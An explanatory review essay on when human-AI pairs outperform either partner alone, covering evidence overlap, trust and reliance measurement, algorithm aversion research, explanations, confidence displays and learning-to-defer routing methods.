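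In the first two rows, the pair gets worse as the AI gets better. Suppose the person has ten cues and the AI has only some of the same ten. If it has one, she counts that cue twice, which hardly matters. If it has three or four, those count double, so a misleading cue among them can too easily decide the answer. If it has all ten, every cue counts double and her answer is the same as it would have been without the AI. Her accuracy is lowest when the AI has about a third of her cues, so improving the AI from one cue to three makes her less accurate.

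Even when double-counting leaves her answer unchanged, it makes her too confident. If she is 80% sure and an AI with identical evidence is also 80% sure, treating the two judgements as independent would make her 94% sure. That matters whenever a decision depends on how sure she is, as it did for the doctor deciding whom to treat.

The losses in the table are small. The formula implies that if both answers are equally likely and the person trusts the AI fully, double-counting alone can never leave the pair more than about 1.4 percentage points below its better member. Kong and colleagues prove that if one answer is more common than the other, the pair does worse than its better member under a wider range of conditions. Still, a pair that falls well short of its better member probably has some other problem, such as too much or too little trust.

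### Why some distrust can help

In the earlier example, the AI has capability 1 and the person already has all of its evidence. If she trusts the AI fully, the pair is right 82.9% of the time. Halving the weight she gives the AI raises this to 83.7%, and doubling the weight lowers it to 81.4%. She still doesn't realise that the AI is repeating her own evidence, but trusting it less reduces the harm this does.

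Distrusting an AI makes decisions less accurate when the AI has new information. If its evidence is wholly separate from the decision-maker's, halving the weight she gives its advice lowers the pair's accuracy from 89.0% to 88.1%. An improving AI will also overtake the pair sooner, because she makes less use of its advice. The best level of trust therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps and how capable the AI is. Training everyone to match their trust to an AI's accuracy could make some people worse at deciding if they don't also learn to notice when its advice repeats what they already know.

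Kong and colleagues propose training the AI to predict what people miss. In their model, for a given AI accuracy, the pair is always more accurate when the AI's evidence overlaps less with the person's. They also suggest withholding the advice when the AI is weak and its evidence mostly repeats the person's.

### The test on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The analysis covers 315 of the workers, who answered each question alone, stated their confidence, talked to the AI and then answered again. They gave 2,199 pairs of before-and-after answers where the AI had recommended a definite option.

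People's accuracy rose from 61.2% before the conversation to 82.4% after it. People working with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% accuracy of the AI's own recommendations. People working with Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the AI's recommendations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of 0.285, a little over a quarter of what a perfect reasoner would have given it. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they still ended up with its answer in 70% of cases. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. When the adviser was Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the actual people. The rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's average accuracy on each question,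 whereas people could read the AI's answer and sometimes see that its reasoning was poor.

The estimate of a quarter calls for some caution. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over about 50 attempts. The workers never saw those results, so a sensible person in their position might also give the AI less weight than the model prescribes. Hullman and colleagues make a similar complaint, that experimenters often fault people for not using knowledge they didn't have. The estimate also ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers treat questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, though the whole range is far below 1.

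The AI's scores also overstate how accurate it is on its own. They leave out the roughly one quarter of conversations in which it didn't recommend a definite option, and the AI may have picked up useful hints from the person it was talking to. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, which covered the same two models and three subjects, Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right by itself.

The test provides much less evidence about correlation neglect. One method of estimating awareness gave 0.315 and another gave 1, the highest possible value. Both estimates rule out complete neglect, but they are too far apart to establish much else. The methods also gave different estimates of overlap for GPT-4o, 7% and 48%. Kong and colleagues prefer the method that gave 7%, which put overlap at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and zero in moral reasoning. With trust as low as 0.285, the model predicts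 harm from a weak AI only if overlap exceeds about 86%. Conditions in ChatBench were never close to these, so the prediction that good advice can make people worse remains untested there.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A perfect reasoner in this model knows how much her evidence overlaps with the AI's. In practice, a person might know only how confident she and the AI each are. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask what a pair can guarantee in that case if both partners are perfectly calibrated.

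A fixed rule for combining judgements takes the partners' stated probabilities and returns a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident. A rule is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate partner, whatever the situation. This is a modest requirement, but a theorem shows that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, except possibly when another partner is completely certain.

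A made-up set of 100 questions shows how a reasonable rule can fail:

| Questions | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | yes |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | no |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | no |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | yes |

A person and an AI can both be calibrated and still do worse together than either does alone. In one example, they each estimate the probability that the answer is yes for the same 100 questions. The person says 80% on 75 questions, and the answer to 60 of them is yes. She says 40% on the other 25, and the answer to 10 of them is yes. The AI's totals are the same, but it gives a different probability from hers on 30 of the questions. If each answers yes at 80% and no at 40%, each gets 75 questions right alone. If they average their probabilities, or follow whoever is more confident, they say yes on all 30 questions where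 they disagree and are wrong every time, so together they get only 60 right.

This happens because a calibrated person who says 80% is right in 80% of all such cases, but may be right more or less often in those where the AI disagrees. A calibrated partner who is completely certain is always right, but this guarantee doesn't extend to one who is 95% sure. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one partner could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

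The theorem shows only that confidence alone can't guarantee synergy, and averaging may still work well in most real situations. Peng and colleagues describe two ways to do better. The first is to combine the opinions of partners whose errors are independent, which is safe, but nobody can generally ensure that independence for a person and an AI. The second is to collect data on how the two behave together. Someone who had learned from past cases that the answer is usually no when these partners disagree would get 90 of the 100 questions right using the same forecasts.

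The theorem also may not apply when the person looks at the case itself. Campagner and colleagues prove that a pair that keeps any answer both partners agree on achieves synergy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the pair sides with the person, and the AI is right in more than half of those where it sides with the AI. Three of their seven clinical case studies showed synergy. In the other four, clinicians who kept their own answer against the AI's were wrong more often than right.

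### How much correlated errors matter

Collecting data on how a person and an AI behave together takes time, and by then the AI may have changed. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study someone who knows how good her own estimates are and how they relate to the AI's, but is unsure how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. They ask when she can be certain that using the AI will beat working alone, which is a question about augmentation. If she knew everything about the AI's accuracy, any new information from it would help. If she doesn't, she has a guarantee only when

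$$\gamma < \delta \times n$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's (a measure of how far the two go wrong in the same direction), $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and $n$ is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in her estimates is noise, $\gamma$ must be below 0.2. If only 10% is noise, as for a better expert, $\gamma$ must be below 0.05. The condition always holds if the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, as long as the AI tracks the truth at all.

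Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on future events is unavoidable, because an outcome nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The researchers also tried prompts that told the AI to think differently from people or to correct their likely mistakes. Only one of the 12 combinations they tested turned a positive correlation negative.

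*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the bolder claim that no rule based on answers and confidence can produce synergy if the partners' errors are correlated above a certain threshold. When both partners are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance, the paper puts that threshold at roughly their accuracy. Among the 4,000 human-AI pairs it analysed on image classification, those below the threshold gained 4.2 points over the better partner, while those above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance.

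The sharp cut-off is doubtful. The paper's formula gives impossible correlations, above 1, for partners who are right 80% of the time. In Kong and colleagues' model, two equally capable partners can gain from ideal weighting unless their evidence is identical, but the gain becomes tiny as overlap approaches 100%. The image data fit that gradual decline about as well as they fit a threshold. In both accounts, shared errors leave a pair less to gain.

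### What the models leave out

All of these models describe a person who receives an opinion and combines it with her own. In a conversation, she can also ask the AI what its answer is based on and discover that it used the same test result she did. She can give it information it didn't have, or the two can arrive at an answer that neither had come up with. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of exchange from their results, and Kong and colleagues call their own rule for combining evidence a substantial simplification.

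The models also hold the person's habits fixed. Amin and colleagues leave it to future work to study how people might gradually learn when an AI is repeating what they know. The expected overlap stays the same if an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, but it could change if the AI gains access to new kinds of data or the person starts paying attention to different things. Every result here depends on there being a right answer, so the models don't cover judgement calls.

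### Does automation win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This is because, in their model, a person who weighs the evidence wrongly eventually adds more error than information.

How soon that happens depends heavily on overlap and trust. For a person who is right 84.1% of the time alone and neglects overlap completely, the formula gives the following accuracy at which the AI alone starts to beat the pair:

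| Overlap | With full trust | With the trust estimated on ChatBench (0.285) |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 93.6% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| 50% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.0% | 84.6% |

When the person's evidence overlaps little with the AI's, distrust of the AI causes most of the harm. At 10% overlap, a person who learned to trust the AI fully could remain useful until the AI was right 99.2% of the time, even if she never learned to notice repeated evidence.

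The conclusion also assumes that nothing stops the AI from improving. Amin and colleagues allow for cues that an AI can't access, such as some of what a doctor observes in the room with a patient. If the AI's evidence is weaker than the doctor's, the AI can never become the best of the three options, however well it uses that evidence. "Unavoidable" therefore fits tasks such as chess or exam questions, where all the relevant evidence is in the data, better than it fits a bedside examination.

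Using AI better wouldn't keep people valuable indefinitely, either. A person who reasons perfectly never makes the pair's decisions worse than the AI's alone, but if the AI gets all of her evidence, she can't make them better. An employer who counts the cost of her time might stop paying for her well before then.

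## What makes people follow or ignore an AI's advice?

Kong and colleagues model trust as the numerical weight a person gives to an AI's evidence. Psychologists measure something similar in experiments on advice, and have tried many ways of raising or lowering it. Some found that people abandon an accurate algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Others found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's, or accept wrong advice from a machine.

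### First answer, advice, final answer

In the standard experiment, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a participant answers a question, sees some advice and then answers again. If the answers are numbers, the *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

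A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed the same advice more closely if the researchers described it as an algorithm's rather than other people's. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice (a "weight of advice" of 0.45), which would be a change from 143 pounds to 152. Those who thought it came from other people moved an average of 30% of the way, which would be a change from 143 to 149. Both labels were true, since the advice was an average of 415 people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

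The formula doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, so researchers instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. The design also requires people to answer before seeing the advice. A radiologist who sees the AI's score from the start doesn't do this, so she may rely on advice differently from people in these experiments.

### Following advice and following it well

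Weight of advice measures how far people move toward advice, but how far they should move depends on how good the advice is. How often people agree with an AI is even less informative, because they would have given many of the same answers without it. Researchers therefore often count over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a version that measures how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people whose first answer is right keep it despite incorrect advice.

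Even these counts can mislead, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The radiologist from the first section and her program disagree on 26 of 100 scans, and the program is right on 18 of them. Suppose she switches to the program's answer on 11 of those 18, and also on 5 of the 8 where she was right. She then reads 76 scans correctly, while the program alone reads 80 correctly, so she seems to have relied on it too little. But on 17 of her 24 errors, her final answer was the program's wrong one (both were wrong from the start on 12, and she switched from a right answer on 5), so she also seems to have relied on it too much.

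Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, here 16 out of 26. They then compare the person's score with three others. The figures below assume that a perfect reasoner could work out who was right on every scan:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| The radiologist with the program | 76 |
| Always following the better partner | 80 |
| Following the program on 16 disagreements, chosen perfectly | 86 |
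| Choosing perfectly on all 26 disagreements | 88 |

The gap between 86 and 88 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the program slightly too rarely. The gap between 76 and 86 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong scans. To compare experiments, the researchers divide both losses by the most a perfect reasoner could gain over the better partner, which is 8 points here.

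When they applied this method to the law school questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), they found that people relied on the AI too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing from the people's answers. No way of presenting the advice could have produced much synergy.

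Changing someone's overall trust can help even when their discrimination loss is large. The radiologist would gain 4 points by following the program every time, although the method would then record a reliance loss of 8 points and no discrimination loss. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad may do best to always follow the stronger partner, at least until she learns to tell the difference.

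### Aversion after seeing mistakes

The idea that people unreasonably avoid algorithms comes largely from five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 participants used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw how accurate they, the model or both were on 15 practice cases, while others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own ten official forecasts or the model's.

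In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This included two studies in which people ranked US states by airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In one study, this last difference could have been due to chance once the researchers left out those who had seen the human do better.

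In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Expectations were also very high to begin with. In one of the airline studies, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

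### Preference for algorithms

Logg and colleagues got the opposite result in several tasks. When people predicted the chart positions of songs, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from other people. When they predicted how much one stranger would like another as a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, and on average the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

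Professionals were less receptive. In another experiment, 70 people who worked in US national security gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. That comparison rests on only three events, however, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The best weight to give the advice would have been about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants actually gave weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they underused the algorithm's advice by more. University of Milano-Bicocca's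 *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a similar result, in which people's use of advice fell furthest below the best possible when the adviser was best, even if they knew how good the adviser was.

### What reconciles the findings

Differences in what participants had seen of the algorithm's performance explain part of the conflict. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. Later writers often cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, but its experiments did not show this.

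Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own judgement. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion.

Automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, can exist alongside both patterns because researchers measure it only on cases where the machine is wrong. The radiologist above followed the program on 61% of the disagreements where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. One researcher could truthfully report that she accepted most of the bad advice, and another that she rejected 39% of the good advice. She can't tell good advice from bad, and neither "aversion" nor "bias" describes that problem well.

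Other differences remain unexplained. For example, seeing a computer make mistakes doesn't always put people off its advice. Logg and colleagues mention older experiments by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing its errors.

The largest attempt at a general explanation is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each situation for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task required. People favoured AI (d = 0.27, where d is similar to Hedges' g) when it seemed more capable than people and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach. Otherwise they favoured people (d = −0.50). For example, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for forecasting product sales but prefer a person for diagnosing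 skin cancer.

This explains why someone might accept a sales forecast from an AI but not a diagnosis. It explains less about the airline experiments, where the task stayed the same. Seeing the model's errors could have made it seem less capable, but most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

Aversion may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a mild average aversion (d = −0.21) that approached zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of how competent AI is. Effects were also smaller in more realistic experiments. However, liking AI in general would not make people better at recognising its mistakes.

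### Explanations

One remedy is to have the AI explain its answers, so that people can notice when its reasons are bad. Many early studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than both the people and the teams. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have looked like an improvement.

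They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered law school admission questions. On each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews usually highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, while those for the law school questions were short written arguments. About 100 people completed each version.

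On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words behind its answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. (Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.)

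Bansal and colleagues also tried having the AI argue for its second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less on those questions but were no more accurate overall. Knowing that an AI might be wrong doesn't tell people the right answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw this version with arguments picked out by a researcher found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between designs.

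### Committing first or slowing down

A program can also make people think before they accept its advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait. Researchers call such features *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that these features reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations did. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most, so these features may help least with those most inclined to accept an answer without checking.

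Lower over-reliance doesn't guarantee better decisions. If the radiologist stopped listening to the program, her over-reliance would fall to zero, but her score would also fall from 76 to 70. Committing first could likewise lead people to use good advice too little, if it makes them defend their first answer. In experiments where everyone commits first, people typically give another person's advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35, when about 0.5 would usually be best.

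Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing an AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction immediately. The experiment found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy, false alarms or missed cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and think this conclusion needs another look, because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups. The effect of making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice probably depends on the task. Kokje and colleagues (2026), who studied AI advice on whether two photographs show the same face, likewise found no single design that suits every use.

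### Showing the AI's confidence

Confidence figures should help with discrimination, since they give people a reason to treat one answer differently from another. But they help only if the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This property is called *metacognitive sensitivity*, and it is different from calibration.

Suppose a person is right on 75% of questions, however confident the AI is. One AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question. She does best by always following it, which makes her right 80% of the time. Another AI reports 95% confidence on half the questions and 55% on the other half, and is right that often on each half. It is right on only 75% of questions overall, but she can follow it on the first half and trust herself on the second, which makes her right 85% of the time. Both AIs are perfectly calibrated, but the second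 is more useful to her even though it is less accurate.

An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) confirmed that people made better decisions when an AI had greater metacognitive sensitivity. But high confidence ratings can also increase people's trust in an AI when its information is inaccurate, according to research cited by Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) in *Metacognitive sensitivity*.

This may be one reason why showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, which combined many different systems. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review-reading AI's confidence scores before using them, because the original scores were badly calibrated. Their experiment can't show how much the scores helped, since everyone who received the AI's advice saw them.

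### The person's own confidence

People also need to know when to trust themselves. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School studied this in a 440-person experiment published in August 2026 and described in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026). After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. Participants then rated their confidence, saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, and made a final prediction. The researchers made up the estimate, always setting it above or below the participant's own.

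Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The gap was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This suggests that people decide whether to take advice partly based on how sure they are, which helps only if their confidence reflects their accuracy.

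Participants were less confident in their answers after seeing the advice, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it and kept their own answers. Every group received advice, so some of the drop might have happened without it. Because the estimates contained no real information, the experiment can't show whether such doubts are useful when an AI has information the person lacks.

In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, by contrast, advice made people more confident. Their average confidence rose from 71 out of 100 to 80 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to 75 when they thought it came from people. One likely reason is that the advice, 163 pounds, was close to many people's first guess and so reassured them, whereas the advice in the 2026 experiment always contradicted them.

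Neither experiment used a working chatbot. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), it is still unclear how people's confidence in themselves and in the system affects whether they take advice from generative AI. The ChatBench data suggest that people still underuse good advice from a language model.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Over-reliance may sometimes be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose an AI is wrong on one question in five and each mistake costs the user 10 cents. Checking every answer would save her at most 2 cents per question on average. If a check takes 30 seconds and her time is worth $12 an hour, each check costs her 10 cents, so she is better off accepting the AI's answers unchecked. If an explanation cuts the check to 5 seconds, it costs less than 2 cents and becomes worthwhile.

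Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in several studies where people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. They varied the effort and rewards involved in doing the task and in relying on the AI, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations. They argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, so over-reliance isn't an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

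This could explain why Bansal and colleagues' explanations failed. A law school question took people about a minute, and even after reading a persuasive argument for the AI's answer, they would still have to compare it with the other options. Explanations are unusually easy to verify in mazes, because a person can follow the proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis or a hiring recommendation can be checked so easily.

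### Feedback on results

Telling people which answers turned out to be right should help them learn when to trust an AI, and Berger and colleagues' reanalysis gives this some tentative support. But feedback made people's choices worse in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, where the researchers decided at random who would see results. In the first study, they asked participants how often their own and the model's forecasts came within five percentiles of the truth:

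| | Estimate without feedback | Estimate after seeing both sets of results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's forecasts | 46.5% | 36.7% | 17.8% |
| The participant's own forecasts | 37.0% | 31.6% | 13.8% |

(The actual figures follow from the bonuses, which paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that came close enough.)

Feedback made people's estimates of the model's accuracy more realistic, and on average they still thought it was more accurate than they were. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human forecaster. They had overestimated both the model and themselves, but corrected their view of the model more.

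The result may not carry over to someone who takes advice one case at a time. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose either the model or the human outright, so feedback could not help them learn which of the model's forecasts to accept. Bansal and colleagues' workers could learn this because they found out after every question whether they were right. But the study had no group without feedback for comparison, so the effect of feedback is unknown.

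Giving people some control over a model's forecasts may keep them from rejecting it completely. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their changes may make some forecasts worse, but if only small changes are allowed, they will usually lose less accuracy than they would by ignoring a model that forecasts better than they do.

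## Which decisions should go to the person and which to the machine?

A person who takes advice from an AI has to judge every piece of it, and most experiments find that people do this rather badly. An organisation can avoid the problem by assigning each case to the person or the AI in advance, or by collecting both answers separately and combining them with a formula. *AutoAnalysis*, the meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, offers some encouragement because it found more synergy in experiments that split the task between the person and the AI than in the others.

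### The 1951 list

In 1951 a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. It included two short lists, now known together as the Fitts list, of what people and machines each did better:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| noticing faint sights and sounds | responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
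| recognising patterns | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising | storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgement | |

The committee was careful to compare people with the machines of its day. Software has since become very good at recognising patterns and recalling facts, so at least two entries in the left-hand column are now doubtful.

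Updating the list would not make it much more useful, because its entries are too broad. "Recognising patterns", for example, could go in either column depending on the patient, since a program might recognise tumours better than a radiologist on most scans but worse on scans of women who have had breast surgery.

### Routing one case at a time

Routing makes the comparison separately for each case. Let $p_A(x)$ be the chance that the AI is right about case $x$, $p_H(x)$ the chance that the person is right, and $c(x)$ the cost of the person's time. The case goes to the person if

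$$p_H(x) - c(x) \ge p_A(x)$$

The cost $c$ has to be a fraction of the cost of a mistake, so that it is in the same units as the probabilities. If a mistake costs a hospital $500 on average and a radiologist's reading costs $10, $c$ is 0.02.

The radiologist from the first section gets 70 of 100 scans right and her program gets 80. Suppose the scans are of three kinds:

| Scans | Number | Program right | Radiologist right |
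|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 48 | 39 |
| Dense breast tissue | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| Earlier surgery | 20 | 11 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 70 |

She is right on 80% of the surgery scans and the program on 55%, because she can read the patient's notes and it can't. Asking her therefore prevents an average of one mistake in every four of these scans, which is worthwhile unless the time she takes to read four scans matters more than avoiding one mistake. If she reads those 20 scans and the program handles the other 80, she gets 16 right and the program gets 48 + 21 = 69, for a total of 85. That is more than either would get right alone, and she has 80 fewer scans to read.

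A simpler rule would give her every scan on which the program's confidence is below 80%. She would then read the dense scans as well, and the total would fall to 48 + 15 + 16 = 79, which is worse than the program alone. The program's confidence is low on dense scans, but she reads them even less reliably than the program does.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) made this point in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced *learning to defer*, the family of methods that train a program to decide when to hand a case over. Earlier methods, known as rejection learning, let a program decline to answer when it was unsure, at a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which whoever takes over is equally reliable on every case. In their example, a program that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment should still make the call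 if the doctor is even worse at it.

The same reasoning applies to bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should decide more of that group's cases itself. Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer could make the combined decisions both more accurate and fairer, but their experiments used simulated decision-makers.

Routing cases between a person and a machine can't help if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a proof of this by Donahue and colleagues, which also covers partners whose error rates don't vary between kinds of case. If the program were also better on the surgery scans, the best division would give it every scan. Breast-screening programmes have tested a related form of triage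 on real patients, and other researchers have tried routing on fact-checks and safety judgements.

### Training a program to ask

In practice nobody hands the program a table like the one above. It has to learn from past cases for which the right answer and the person's answer are both on record. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a neat way to do this, which is to treat "ask the person" as one more answer the program can give. The program spreads its probability over the ordinary answers and this extra one, and training minimises

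$$-\log q_{\text{right answer}} - \mathbb{1}[\text{person was right}]\,\log q_{\text{ask}}$$

where $q$ is the probability the program puts on each option. The first term rewards it for favouring the right answer. The second rewards it for favouring "ask", but only on cases that the person got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough program, $q$ for an ordinary answer settles at that answer's true probability divided by $1 + p_H$, and $q$ for "ask" settles at $p_H$ divided by $1 + p_H$. On a surgery scan, the program's best answer gets 0.55/1.8, or 0.31, and "ask" gets 0.80/1.8, or 0.44, so the program asks the person. On a dense scan, its best answer gets 0.47 and "ask" gets 0.33, so it answers. Picking the largest $q$ therefore gives the routing rule, except that it doesn't account for the person's time.

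A more obvious method is to train one program to answer, train another to predict when the person will be right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show that this also works when the programs are flexible enough, but can fail when they are simple. Their example has two groups of cases, and the person is perfect on the larger one. A simple program trained on all the cases fits neither group. If it is trained together with the routing rule, it can ignore the larger group, which goes to the person, and get the smaller group right.

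Either way, the program needs a lot of evidence about the person. If she gets 16 of 20 surgery scans right, her long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and at the bottom of that range she is barely better than the program. A hospital would need far more than 20 of her past readings to route such scans with confidence.

### A person who gets tired

These early methods assume that a person's accuracy doesn't change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper replaces $p_H(x)$ in the rule with a value that changes over time. If the radiologist's accuracy on surgery scans had dropped from 80% to 50% by the evening, the program should read those scans itself.

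Their program estimates the person's current accuracy from whether her recent answers were right. This made routing more accurate on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the people were again simulated, some with accuracy curves taken from real annotators. But the program gets her results only on the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them after a bad run, it has no evidence that she has recovered. In radiology, the results may also arrive far too late to show how tired someone is today.

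Sending cases to a person can itself tire her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how each case sent to the person affects how well she does on later ones. One simulated person starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and eventually declines to 70%. The program therefore can't decide just by comparing her with the machine on the current case, because a case on which she is only slightly better may use up attention she will need for a harder one. It has to plan the whole session, within limits on how many cases she gets.

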